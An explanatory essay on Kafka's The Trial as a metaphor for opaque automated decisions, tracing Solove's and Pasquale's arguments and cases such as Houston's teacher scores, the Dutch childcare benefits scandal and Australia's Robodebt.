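# Kafka's The Trial as a metaphor for opaque algorithmic decisions

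## What happens in The Trial, and which parts of it are compared with automated decisions?

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, a court arrests a bank official, Josef K., keeps him under accusation for a year and then has him killed, without ever telling him the charge. Legal scholars and critics use the novel as a metaphor for automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software makes or that are based closely on a score or flag it produces. In *Privacy and Power* (2001), the law professor Daniel Solove used the metaphor to make an argument about computer databases. In *Kafka in the Age of AI* (2024), he and Woodrow Hartzog extended it to machine-learning systems.

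A refused loan is an everyday example of an automated decision. A woman applies to a bank online, the bank's software calculates a score from her records, and a minute later a message turns her down. Those records are her dossier, the file an institution uses to make decisions about a person. The software is a black box if people can see its inputs and the resulting score but not how it got from one to the other. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in terms a person can understand, such as "your debts are too high for your income" rather than a table of ten thousand numerical weights. Opacity means that the applicant has no way to understand the decision, whether because of the bank's secrecy, a law that protects that secrecy, or complexity. Due process is the legal requirement of fair procedure, which includes notice of the case against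 a person and a chance to answer it. Josef K. never gets this notice, so his chances to answer do him little good.

### The manuscript and its author

Kafka drafted the opening sentence of *The Trial* in August 1914 and worked on the book through 1915. He wrote the beginning and the end first, then the scenes between them in no fixed order, using several notebooks at once. He never finished it, and left 161 loose pages, torn from the notebooks and bundled into chapters, with no note of their sequence. He had told his friend and literary executor Max Brod to burn his unpublished work, but after Kafka's death in 1924 Brod instead put the bundles in order and published the novel in Berlin in April 1925. The Berliner Festspiele's *Franz Kafka. The entire Trial* describes a later exhibition at the Martin-Gropius-Bau in Berlin that displayed the manuscript page by page in Brod's order. Any argument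 based on how K.'s case develops through the middle chapters therefore depends partly on Brod's order, though Kafka himself placed the arrest at the beginning and the execution at the end.

Kafka knew from his own job how an office judges people by their files. Bookforum recounts that the Workmen's Accident Insurance Institute in Prague hired him in 1908, soon after his law degree. He rose to be its Senior Legal Secretary. The institute sorted firms into risk classes, which set their premiums, and Kafka's office papers include a 1910 document on a weaving mill's appeal against its class and a 1915 paper, *Risk Classification and Accident Prevention in War time*. He worked there willingly, and First of the Month's *The Organization Man* calls him a brilliant innovator of social and legal reform.

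### The arrest and the first hearing

On the morning of his thirtieth birthday, K. wakes to find two policemen in his lodgings. When he asks why he is under arrest, one of them answers, "That's something we're not allowed to tell you." K. fetches his birth certificate and demands to see a warrant, but they reply that they are junior officers who know hardly anything about identity cards. Their supervisor, who has set up a desk in another lodger's bedroom, confirms the arrest but says of whether K. faces a charge, "I don't even know whether you are or not." That evening K.'s landlady consoles him by saying that the matter is very complicated and is "something that you don't really need to understand anyway."

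Solove and Hartzog begin with this scene. Much like the supervisor, a bank clerk who reads a refusal off a screen can announce the result but can't explain it. Their summary simplifies the novel a little by having the arresting officials tell K. that a secret court has a dossier on him. In the novel, the policemen don't mention a dossier. They say only that the high officials find out what sort of person they are arresting before they issue a warrant. K. hears about the files much later, and secondhand.

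A caller then summons him by telephone to a hearing on the following Sunday, giving him the building but no hour. K. decides on nine o'clock, because courts open then on weekdays, and runs to get there. He climbs through a tenement, asking at each door for a joiner he has invented, and finds the court in session behind a washerwoman's room on the fifth floor. The judge tells him he should have come an hour and five minutes ago, thumbs through a worn notebook and says, "you are a house painter?" K. replies that he is the chief clerk of a large bank. Half the room roars with laughter, and the judge does not correct the mistake.

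The wrong entry in the notebook is the closest thing in the book to a data error. K. himself suggests that the order may have been to arrest some house painter, someone as innocent as he is, but Kafka never settles whether he is right. The only evidence of a mix-up is this one entry, and the proceeding carries on regardless. That isn't enough to show that the whole case came from confused records, which would have suited the comparison with automated decisions.

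### Closed records and a lawyer's progress

K.'s uncle takes him to a lawyer, Huld, whose long speeches contain most of what modern writers borrow. The court keeps its proceedings secret from the public and, as far as it can, from the accused. Neither K. nor his lawyer can see the court records or the indictment, so the first written submission contains anything relevant to the charge "only by a lucky coincidence." The court might not read the submission anyway, and usually mislays it. Strictly, the law does not allow a defence but only tolerates one. A defence depends on the lawyer's private acquaintance with officials, and even an official who agrees with the lawyer in conversation may go back to his office and write the opposite in his report.

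According to Huld, the officials know almost as little as the accused. A junior official does not know where a case came from or where it goes next. He handles only the part the law assigns him and never studies the final verdict or the reasons for it. Secrecy therefore explains only some of K.'s difficulty, because most of the people he meets could not tell him the reasons even if they wanted to. Nobody in the book has met the higher judges, and K. never gets past the examining judges, who hold the lowest rank.

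Months go by. Huld reports progress at every visit, but K. "could never be told what sort of progress it was," and the first submission is still not ready. K. resolves to write his own, then finds that, because he does not know the charge, he would have to recall and examine "every tiny action and event from the whole of his life." This is perhaps the novel's clearest illustration of why due process begins with notice. A person who knows the accusation can answer it directly instead of having to defend their whole life. The woman who was refused a loan has a smaller version of the same problem if nobody tells her which entry in her dossier counted against her.

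### Titorelli's three outcomes

A client of the bank sends K. to Titorelli, who paints the judges' portraits. Titorelli inherited the post from his father, along with a lot of gossip about the court. He asks what sort of acquittal K. wants and lists "absolute acquittal, apparent acquittal and deferment."

Absolute acquittal ends the case and erases all record of the indictment, the trial and even the acquittal. Titorelli can do nothing to bring it about, and he has never seen one in all the trials he has followed since boyhood. Legends tell of such acquittals in earlier times, but the court does not publish its final decisions, and nobody can cite the legends in court.

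Titorelli can arrange an apparent acquittal. He would write a statement that K. is innocent, take it to the judges he knows, collect their signatures and give it to the judge in charge, who would let K. go. But these are junior judges, who can lift the charge only for a time. Only the highest court can acquit for good. The file keeps moving up to the higher courts and back down, and an outsider might think everyone had forgotten it, but Titorelli says, "No documents ever get lost, the court forgets nothing." One day a judge picks up the file, notices that the case is still active and orders an immediate arrest. This can happen years later, or the accused can come home from his acquittal to find a man waiting to arrest him again. A second acquittal is followed by a third arrest, and so on.

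Deferment keeps the case permanently in its earliest stage. It takes less effort at any one time, but the effort never stops, because the accused must visit the judge regularly, stay on good terms with him and sit through short interrogations held for show. In return, he is safe from sudden re-arrest. K. sees that both practicable options prevent a real acquittal as well as a conviction.

Solove quotes Titorelli's speech about the circulating file at length. It reads like a description of a database, since the record outlasts the matter it was about and any later official can reopen it. Taken with Huld's account, the speech also shows that the court keeps the file against the accused while the papers he hands in go missing. Both men are doubtful witnesses, however. Titorelli ends the interview by selling K. a stack of identical moorland landscapes, and K. never sees the file himself.

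### "Before the Law"

Near the end, K. goes to the cathedral to show it to an Italian business contact of the bank, who does not appear. A priest calls out K.'s name from the pulpit, introduces himself as the prison chaplain and says that the case is going badly. He explains that the proceedings gradually turn into the verdict. He then warns K. that he is deceiving himself about the court, and tells him a story from the opening paragraphs of the law. Kafka had already published the story on its own in 1915 as "Before the Law."

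A man from the country comes to the law and asks to go in. A doorkeeper says he cannot let him in now, but perhaps later. The door is open and the doorkeeper has stepped aside, so the man bends down to look through. The doorkeeper laughs and says the man is welcome to try, but warns him that he is powerful, and only the lowliest of the doorkeepers. He says that each room beyond has a stronger doorkeeper than the last, and that he himself cannot bear the sight of the third. The man had supposed that the law was open to anyone at any time, but when he looks at the doorkeeper's fur coat, big hooked nose and long thin beard, he decides to wait for permission.

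The doorkeeper gives the man a stool, and he sits beside the door for days and then years, asking repeatedly to be let in. Sometimes the doorkeeper questions him about his home, without much interest. The man gives away everything he brought as bribes, and the doorkeeper accepts it all, saying he does so only so that the man won't think he has left something untried. In time the man forgets the other doorkeepers and believes that this one is the only obstacle. At first he curses his luck aloud, then he just grumbles, and finally he begs the fleas in the doorkeeper's collar to put in a word for him. His eyes fail, but in the darkness he sees a light shining from the doorway that nothing can put out. Close to death, he asks for the first time why nobody else has come to this door, if everyone wants to reach the law. The doorkeeper shouts into his fading hearing that nobody else could have got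 in here, since "this entrance was meant only for you. Now I'll go and close it."

K. says at once that the doorkeeper cheated the man by telling him the one useful fact only when he could no longer use it. The priest answers that the man had not asked before, and that the doorkeeper did his duty. He then reports other opinions. One is that the doorkeeper is the one deceived, because he is a simple fellow who has never been far inside and must stay at his post, while the man came freely and could have left. Another is that nobody may judge the doorkeeper, because he belongs to the law. K. objects that this would mean taking everything the doorkeeper says as true. The priest replies, "you only have to accept it as necessary," which K. calls a depressing view.

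Solove and Hartzog read the parable as a case of submission without force, and use it to question whether legal rights help people like K. In their retelling, the doorkeeper "recommends" that the man stay out. In Kafka's text, he refuses permission and backs the refusal with a threat, though he never touches the man and never shuts the door while the man is alive.

### The execution, and what the comparison drops

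On the eve of K.'s thirty-first birthday, two men in top hats come to his lodgings, though nobody has announced a verdict. They walk him to a quarry, lay his head on a stone and pass a butcher's knife back and forth above him. K. understands that he is supposed to take the knife and kill himself, but he does not. He wonders where the judge he never saw is. One man grips his throat while the other stabs him, and K.'s last words are "Like a dog!"

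Solove says that the novel exaggerates, and that it is useful for what the exaggeration reveals. He takes from it the dossier, the closed records, the hidden higher officials and the lack of any say for the person concerned. He compares these with decisions about loans, jobs and licences, which institutions grant or refuse based on records that leave out much of the person's story.

Shorter versions of the comparison also tend to leave out that K. stays free after his arrest. The supervisor assumes he will want to go to work and has brought three junior clerks from the bank to ease his return. The court holds its hearings on Sundays so as not to disturb his job. A refused loan or a stopped benefit does harm immediately, whereas K.'s arrest changes almost nothing until he begins to think about it all day.

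K. also often seeks out the court himself. When no second summons arrives, he returns to the courtroom uninvited and finds it empty, with an indecent picture in one of the judge's books. He is sitting dressed in black when the executioners arrive, and on the way to the quarry he hurries them past a policeman who looks ready to intervene. Solove remarks on K.'s pursuit of the court and says that being ignored by it torments K. more than the arrest did.

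The last is guilt. In the first sentence of David Wyllie's translation (Project Gutenberg, 2005), K. "knew he had done nothing wrong." The German verb form leaves open whether he had, and another translator, Breon Mitchell, wrote "truly wrong" to keep some of the doubt. One of the policemen claims that the authorities do not look for guilt but are drawn out by it. When K. protests his innocence in the cathedral, the priest replies that "that is how the guilty speak." K. also does wrong in his private life. On the night of his arrest he forces his kisses on a fellow lodger, Miss Bürstner, and on his last walk he follows a woman who may be her, so as not to forget "the reproach she represented for him." Treating K. as a blameless citizen with a faulty record means ignoring all of this. The woman who was refused a loan can at least hope to prove that her record is wrong, but neither K. nor the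 reader is given a charge to check his conduct against.

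## Why did Daniel Solove prefer Kafka to Orwell?

When Solove published his article in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2001, American lawyers already used George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to talk about databases. In the novel, a totalitarian government personified by Big Brother watches citizens through a telescreen in every home, and nobody can tell when someone is looking. In 1974 the Supreme Court justice William Douglas listed the credit bureaus, police forces and federal agencies that were compiling dossiers and concluded that Americans lived in "an Orwellian age." Later writers noticed that companies held many of the files, so they spoke of "Little Brothers," but they otherwise kept Orwell's metaphor. Solove thought the metaphor was wrong because it led people to look for a spy and an exposed secret, and he believed that databases do most of their harm without either.

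### Where Big Brother falls short

Solove credits Orwell with treating privacy as a question of political power and not just of hurt feelings. He also accepts that surveillance can change how people behave even when nobody is watching. He illustrates this with the Panopticon, a prison Jeremy Bentham designed in 1791, where inmates in lit cells around a central tower cannot see whether it holds a guard. The philosopher Michel Foucault argued that such inmates come to police themselves. Privacy scholars reasoned about databases in the same way. Paul Schwartz, for instance, wrote that the more an institution knows about a person, the easier it is to force that person to obey.

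Solove answers that most people who build databases have different aims from Big Brother's. Marketers study the differences between customers to sell to them, whereas Big Brother wants to eliminate those differences. Computers also do most of the processing, but he thinks people censor themselves mainly when they expect another person to judge them. He compares being monitored by a computer to being watched by an insect on the wall.

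His best argument is that exposure alone can't explain what is wrong with collecting most of the information in the files. Most entries record things like a person's hobbies, occupation, marital status and shopping, which few people would be embarrassed to reveal. Under the surveillance account, privacy would mostly protect behaviour at the fringes, some of which, such as child pornography, society wants to inhibit.

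American privacy law had the same blind spot. It grew out of an 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis attacked the intrusive press, and it mainly protected seclusion and secrets. Courts therefore rejected claims against people who had obtained an unlisted phone number, sold subscription lists to direct-mail companies, or collected and disclosed someone's insurance history. According to Solove, the danger came from hundreds of collectors adding small facts over many years, and no single collector had done anything a judge would call highly offensive.

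### Power without an evident aim

Solove wanted lawyers to see a harm he called powerlessness, in which an institution makes an important decision about a person from a dossier and the person has no part in the process. To show how this differs from oppression, he compares three novels. Orwell's government rules by force and fear. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the government keeps people docile with conditioning, entertainment and a drug called soma, so that they take part in their own enslavement. Both governments have clear aims, but nobody in *The Trial* can say what the court wants from Josef K. The court doesn't lock him up or take any interest in his politics.

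Solove concludes that an unequal relationship can damage the weaker side whatever the stronger side intends. This makes Kafka useful for thinking about databases, because often no one intends the harm they cause. However, Solove overstates the court's indifference when he writes that it makes no further effort to contact K. after the first hearing, which overlooks the prison chaplain and the two executioners.

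Solove draws on the sociologist Max Weber to explain how harm can arise without malice. Weber thought bureaucracies gain speed and precision by working from rules, files and specialised roles, and become "dehumanized" as they remove personal feeling from their decisions. Solove uses "bureaucracy" to mean this way of working, in companies as much as in governments. Its officials are busy, have limited training and often lack the authority to treat an unusual case differently. In his view, databases made these problems worse but did not create them.

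Often the institution isn't in control either. Solove cites H. Jeff Smith, who studied banks, insurers and credit agencies and found that their executives mostly let privacy policy drift until an outside threat forced them to think about it. Metromail, which sold marketing data, hired prison inmates to type personal details into its databases, and one inmate used the details to write sexually explicit letters to the people concerned.

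Solove's favourite illustration is the case of Timothy McVeigh, a Navy sailor with seventeen years' service (and no relation to the Oklahoma City bomber). A Navy paralegal phoned the internet company AOL, lied about why he was calling, and learned that McVeigh had an account whose profile described him as gay. The Navy then tried to discharge him. The case is an odd choice, because AOL revealed a fact that McVeigh had good reason to hide, and the older idea of privacy covers that harm well enough. Kafka is more helpful for understanding how the disclosure happened, since a customer service worker who bore McVeigh no ill will broke company policy by answering a stranger's question.

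### How a metaphor leads to a remedy

Solove's case for changing the metaphor rests on *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphors are part of how people think, because people understand one kind of thing in terms of another. The legal scholar Jack Balkin added that a metaphor describes a situation selectively and so helps to suppress other descriptions. Solove combines this with John Dewey's point that how people conceive a problem determines which suggestions they consider and which they dismiss. He claims only that Orwell's novel reinforced an existing habit, not that it caused American privacy law to develop as it did.

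Solove uses Amazon as an example, which in 2001 recommended books to customers based on their purchases. Someone who sees the problem as surveillance would want to limit what Amazon collects, but that would end a service Solove found helpful. He was more troubled that Amazon could do whatever it liked with the data afterwards. It had just changed its privacy policy to let it pass on customers' information if it sold assets or went bankrupt.

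Solove's example of an arrest record shows the contrast more clearly. In the 1960s the police arrest a protester for civil disobedience, and a clerk files the arrest under "disorderly conduct," where it looks the same as a vandal's. Suppose an employer finds the entry decades later while screening applicants. A lawyer thinking of Orwell would ask who spied on the protester or revealed her secret, and may see no injury, because the arrest took place in public and the record is open. If the lawyer were thinking of Kafka instead, the question would be how the employer used the entry. It is accurate but leaves out why she was arrested, and she can't explain if nobody tells her that it counted against her. The law could require the employer to tell her, let her add an explanation to the file, or forbid employers to rely on such arrests. Either lawyer might also propose sealing the record, so the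 two metaphors differ less in the laws they support than in whether they treat the protester as harmed.

Solove (2004) describes a real case in *The Digital Person*. Police in Maryland wrongly arrested a woman for burglary, and the state failed to clear the arrest from its databases. Her name and Social Security number then spread to a county database on child protection. She lost her job as a substitute teacher and got it back only after proving the mistake. When she moved to a military day-care centre, she had to answer questions about the arrest again. She later lost a post as a child-care director at a YMCA because she could not get the record erased in time. Her case resembles the apparent acquittal that Titorelli describes, except that she knew what was in the record and got it removed after several years.

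### What *The Digital Person* added

In 2001 Solove called Big Brother the wrong metaphor for databases, but in the book he calls it "incomplete" and says that the two metaphors are "not mutually exclusive." By then he had more government surveillance to account for. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies took a growing interest in companies' data, which they could search for patterns of behaviour they associated with terrorists. Solove describes secret algorithms that calculate how dangerous someone might be, and passengers whom the authorities bar from flying without giving them a reason or a hearing. These cases combine Orwellian data collection with Kafkaesque decisions. He finds the same mixture in John Gilliom's study of American welfare recipients, who faced constant monitoring as well as heavy paperwork and an inflexible bureaucracy.

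Solove still held this position in a 2007 paper on the National Security Agency, quoted in Reason (2013). He wrote that the agency's data mining was a problem even if it uncovered nothing that people wanted to hide, because the harm in *The Trial* is "a suffocating powerlessness" rather than inhibited behaviour.

The book also names the aggregation effect, which the article had only touched on. Pieces of information that reveal little separately can reveal a great deal together. Solove compares the result to a Seurat painting, made of dots. Some pieces also unlock others. For example, a Social Security number reveals almost nothing about its owner but gives access to financial, educational and medical records. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a person's criminal history from reporters, although the events in it had already been public. The justices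 saw a vast difference between papers scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place.

Solove argues that the combined portrait reveals a lot about a person but still distorts them, because its compilers decided beforehand which categories matter. One bank secretly refused credit cards to students of literature, history and art because it assumed they would not repay their debts. Gathering more facts about each student might have produced a fairer picture, but Solove warns that a fuller dossier would also have more control over the person's life. This part of his argument draws little on Kafka. K.'s court has a file, but no scene in the novel shows officials assembling trivial facts into a portrait.

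### The laws that Solove wanted

Two popular proposals fail if powerlessness is the problem. One would give people property rights in their data and let them sell it. Solove objects that people who need a job or medical treatment will sign whatever form the institution gives them. The other, from the writer David Brin, would let everyone watch everyone else, including the powerful. Solove replies that equal access would leave the imbalance of power in place, because individuals generally can't process information into useful knowledge the way large organisations can.

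Solove wanted governments to reconsider which records they publish, and courts to stop treating privacy as another word for secrecy. He thought companies should have to get people's consent before collecting their data, instead of leaving them to opt out, and should have to keep the data secure. Many companies were using Social Security numbers and mothers' maiden names as passwords, although anyone could find both in public records.

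He also recommended the Fair Information Practices, which a US government department drew up in 1973. Under these principles, people can see the records about them, correct errors and refuse to let an organisation reuse their data for a new purpose. These rights give people some of the protections that due process gives a defendant. Solove praised the European Union's data protection directive for going further. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their creditworthiness or conduct.

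In *The Digital Person*, Solove put more weight on what he called architecture, meaning rules for how organisations collect and use data, than on penalties after someone has suffered harm. Zimmer agreed in a review of the book but complained that Solove took the technology as given, when engineers had chosen to design web cookies and automated toll systems in ways that threaten privacy and could design them differently. Solove later lost faith in part of his programme, and in a 2024 essay he and Hartzog argue that giving individuals more power is not the answer.

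### Posner, Corngold and Felten

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had recently argued, in an essay on Orwell and Huxley, that it is a mistake to look for political or economic significance in literature. Solove replies that people already use novels to think about the kind of society they want, and that metaphors are useful "not for their realism" but for where they direct attention. He adds that a metaphor must still fit experience to some degree. This is a good answer to a general objection to using novels in political argument, but it leaves open whether *The Trial* directs attention to the right things.

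Two Princeton professors raised the question of whether Kafka fits before Solove's article was in print. In The Daily Princetonian's *Finding an allegory for net privacy issues*, the Kafka scholar Stanley Corngold said that "Kafka doesn't quite fit." *The Trial* begins with an arrest, which a web user is unlikely to experience, and a web user is more likely to insist on his rights than to say he is guilty.

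Solove's remark about realism deals with the objection about the arrest, but the objection about guilt is harder for him. If *The Trial* is largely about a man's struggle with his own conscience, its main subject has no counterpart in a marketing database. Solove can leave the guilt out, but then he is using only part of the novel. On the other hand, K. starts out much like Corngold's web user, demanding to see a warrant and protesting his innocence. Corngold was also talking about browsing, whereas an applicant whose old arrest turns up in a background check does have to justify herself.

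Zilcosky (2018), in *Kafka, Snowden, and the Surveillance State*, does not mention Solove, but he argues that K.'s guilt strengthens the comparison between Kafka's novels and the NSA programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the 1940s and 1950s, André Gide, Hannah Arendt and Theodor Adorno read Kafka as a prophet of efficient bureaucracies that crush innocent people. Critics later objected that his officials are comically inept and his heroes far from innocent. Theo Elm showed in 1979 how often K. lies, bullies his juniors and uses women.

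Zilcosky accepts both corrections but draws the opposite conclusion from them. The NSA collected more than it could analyse, like the officials in Kafka's *The Castle* who cannot find a file among their overflowing cabinets. And because everyone has done something wrong, the assurance that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear applies to nobody.

This gives K.'s guilt a place in the comparison, but it doesn't fully support Solove's argument. Zilcosky writes about spying, damaged reputations and the fear of an all-seeing ruler, themes Solove had assigned to Orwell. Zilcosky answers the "nothing to hide" slogan by saying that everyone has something to hide, while Solove says that even a person with nothing to hide is harmed. Zilcosky's best evidence of lost files also comes from *The Castle*, whereas in *The Trial* Titorelli tells K. that the court never loses a document.

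The computer scientist Edward Felten told The Daily Princetonian that each metaphor had some use but that he did not see a good one in literature. The newspaper also reported his worry that mixing literature with technology could confuse the policy debate. The 1973 government report behind the Fair Information Practices, which Solove quotes in his book, gives Felten some support. It identified the problem without the help of a novel, describing strangers using records that a person often could not see, let alone contest. Solove could fairly reply that judges and journalists kept talking about Big Brother for decades after reading plain descriptions like that one.

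### From databases to systems that learn

Solove's 2001 argument concerned stored records and routine decisions, but much of it also applies to systems that learn from data. An institution may still base a decision on a person's dossier without giving that person any say. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where the party in power could justify a decision but chooses not to, and points out that this can happen with any use of data science. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes operators who still excuse deliberate opacity by citing trade secrets or the fear that people will game the system. The systems it discusses include language models and autonomous agents.

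The aggregation effect also applies to learning systems, which can combine ordinary facts into a prediction that appears in none of the original records. Solove cited the communication scholar Oscar Gandy's warning that profiles are "inherently conservative" because they reinforce past decisions. This warning applies directly to software that learns from an institution's earlier decisions.

His comparison with the insect on the wall has held up less well. He thought monitoring by computer was milder because it involved no human judgment, but a scoring system produces judgments about people without a human observer. The right to correct a file is also less useful than it was. It helps the woman who was refused a loan if the bank relied on a false entry, but she has nothing to correct if the software calculated a low score from accurate entries.

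## Is an algorithmic black box secret in the way Kafka's court is?

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale asks why people know so little about the companies that rate them, lend to them and rank what they see online. He argues that much of this ignorance is deliberate and that the law protects it. Solove thought databases could leave people powerless without anyone intending it, but Pasquale wants to know who gains from each secret. When people explained events by a "web of causation", Nancy Krieger asked where the spider was. Pasquale borrows her question in his *Interview on the Black Box Society* (2014) with the poet and law professor Lawrence Joseph. In *The Trial*, K. spends a year looking for whoever is behind his case and finds only junior officials.

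### The one-way mirror and the locked file

Pasquale chose the term "black box" because it can mean both a system with hidden workings and a recorder, like the one in an aircraft. He thinks people now live with both, since companies record what people do and use the records in ways those people can't follow. He compares this to a one-way mirror. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he will never learn exactly how the company calculated the score. An analytics firm may score a worker as "unreliable" and never tell her, which leaves her worse off in one respect than K., who knows that he is under arrest.

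The image of a one-way mirror fits the novel only in part. K. can't see into the court, but the officials don't see him very clearly either, and the examining judge takes him for a house painter. In *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, Dewandre, an adviser at the European Commission, similarly doubts that algorithms give a company the complete knowledge of a "super-spy." She also thinks the mirror suggests the wrong remedy, which is to let the watched watch back. In her view, that would give citizens the exhausting job of policing companies, and companies might conclude that bad behaviour is fine as long as nobody sees it. Pasquale partly answers this by treating transparency as only "an interim step on the road to intelligibility." He warns that financiers have often met disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated.

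Pasquale describes three strategies for keeping a black box closed. Real secrecy puts a barrier, such as a lock or a password, around information. Legal secrecy obliges people to keep quiet about what they know, as bank employees must about customers' balances. Obfuscation hides information that has to be disclosed, as when a firm answers an investigator with 30 million pages of documents. He calls the result opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility."

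Kafka's court uses at least two of these three kinds of secrecy. The policeman who says he is not allowed to tell K. the charge is claiming legal secrecy, and the closed court records are secret in the plainest sense. Huld's repeated reports of unspecified progress look like obfuscation, although they come from K.'s own lawyer rather than the court. But none of the three describes the supervisor, who has no secret to keep because he doesn't know whether K. faces a charge.

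A bigger difference lies in Pasquale's word "remediable," which means that somebody could make the system understandable and that the law could require it. In a note, he contrasts this with G. K. Chesterton's idea of a mystery, which people can't solve but can only grow wiser about. The court in *The Trial* is closer to a mystery. A friendly official could conceivably show K. the indictment, but no character can tell him what the law is or what the highest judges want. A lawyer who cites the novel in a trade secret dispute therefore risks making the problem sound more hopeless than it is.

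Pasquale doesn't mention Kafka when he introduces his argument. The dystopias he names are *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Brave New World* and Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* (1985), in which a fly jams a printer at an antiterror agency. The hero, Sam Lowry, tries to fix the resulting error, and the bureaucracy wrongly links him with violent extremists. This plot is closer to Kafka than to Orwell because the trouble starts without malice. But Pasquale says the leaders of Wall Street and Silicon Valley are far more polished than the film's bumbling officials. His interview with Joseph discusses Heraclitus and the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins but doesn't mention Kafka.

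*Electronic Database Black Boxes and the Ghost of Kafka*, a 2005 blog post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, had already linked black boxes to Kafka. It was written by a traveller whom the car-rental company Alamo had put on a "do not rent" list. The agent at the desk could not help, and the national phone line was closed because it was Sunday. The traveller then rented a cheaper car from Enterprise. K. cannot go to another court, and people whose only school district or welfare office decides against them have no alternative either.

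### Rules that nobody wrote

Pasquale thought that complexity mattered less than secrecy in technology companies. That was a reasonable view of search engines in 2015, but it is harder to defend for systems that learn. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) explains that a neural network forms its own internal rules from data, and that its parameters are virtually incomprehensible to humans. If the bank published every number in such a model, the woman who was refused a loan still wouldn't know why. The paper cites Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who call rules inscrutable when they are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent" that people can't practically inspect them. Rules written by hand can also be hard to understand. Programmers wrote the rules of early "expert systems", and users could not follow them.

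This kind of opacity comes closest to the situation of Kafka's supervisor, because even the people in charge may not know the reason for a decision. The opacity is not complete, however. Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish a global explanation of how the whole algorithm works from a local explanation of a single decision. Testers can often get a local explanation by changing the inputs, for example by raising the loan applicant's income a little or deleting one late payment, and seeing whether the answer changes.

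Such a test shows what moved the score but not whether it should have. Beaudouin and colleagues mention an image classifier that may mistake a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. A bank could likewise give an applicant a true explanation of a foolish decision. She would still be better off than K., because she could say that it was foolish. An institution that can't explain its model can often choose a simpler one. Pasquale similarly suggests that financial transactions too complex to explain to outsiders perhaps should not be allowed.

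### Houston's secret formula

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a commercial product from the software company SAS, to measure its teachers' performance. The software predicted each pupil's progress from earlier standardised tests, then used the actual results to estimate the teacher's contribution. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the scores were a significant part of teachers' evaluations between the 2011-12 and 2015-16 school years. Courthouse News reports that the district had announced a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

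SAS treated the formula as a trade secret and would not show it to the teachers or the district. Houston's administrators, much like Kafka's junior officials, were therefore acting on a result they could not check. Seven teachers and their union sued. According to the legal research site Midpage, the district replied that it had given teachers general explanations and that the score was only one factor in a dismissal hearing.

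In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith ruled on 4 May 2017 that the teachers' claim about fair procedure could go forward. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too irrational to use. A teacher had no way to find out whether her score contained a mistake. The district had also told teachers that it could not recalculate just one teacher's score, because a correction might change everyone else's and the district would have to pay for the whole analysis again.

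When an agency makes such decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, Smith wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy," a line that Ravitch (2017) quotes in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*. Smith did not think the answer was to make SAS reveal its formula. The case was settled that October, before trial. As the American Federation of Teachers describes the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers had no independent way to test or challenge them.

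This is a very pure example of what Pasquale calls legal secrecy, and the remedy was available as soon as a judge asked for it. The teachers' problem looked like K.'s until they reached a judge with the power to address it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model gave each claim a risk score and that officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not learn why a claim had scored highly, so they began their review suspecting a family without knowing what it might have done wrong.

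The authority hid much more from the parents, most of it unrelated to machine learning. It ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros, often without clearly explaining what they had done wrong. When parents asked for their dossiers in 2019, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

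A parliamentary committee titled its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned over the affair the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

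The inscrutable model was only one of the ways parents got into trouble. In the best-known group of cases, human investigators suspected a childminding agency, and the tax authority stopped the benefits of hundreds of its customers at the same time. The closest match to *The Trial* in any of these cases is the blacked-out files, which someone redacted by hand. Even if the tax authority had replaced its model with a simple checklist, the parents would still have had to guess what they were accused of.

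### Robodebt and the sum anyone could do

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, centred on a division and used no learned model or secret formula. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office holds yearly income figures. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student has no work for the first half of the year, claims benefits and truthfully reports earning nothing. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits and calculates a debt. The method works only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have earnings that vary.

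The error was simple, yet people found the debts extremely hard to contest. The welfare agency required them to disprove its figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier and from employers that had since closed. The early letters left out the phone number of the team handling the debts. Many recipients didn't realise that the agency had no evidence beyond an average. Like K. drafting his submission, they had to reconstruct their past to answer a claim whose basis they hadn't seen.

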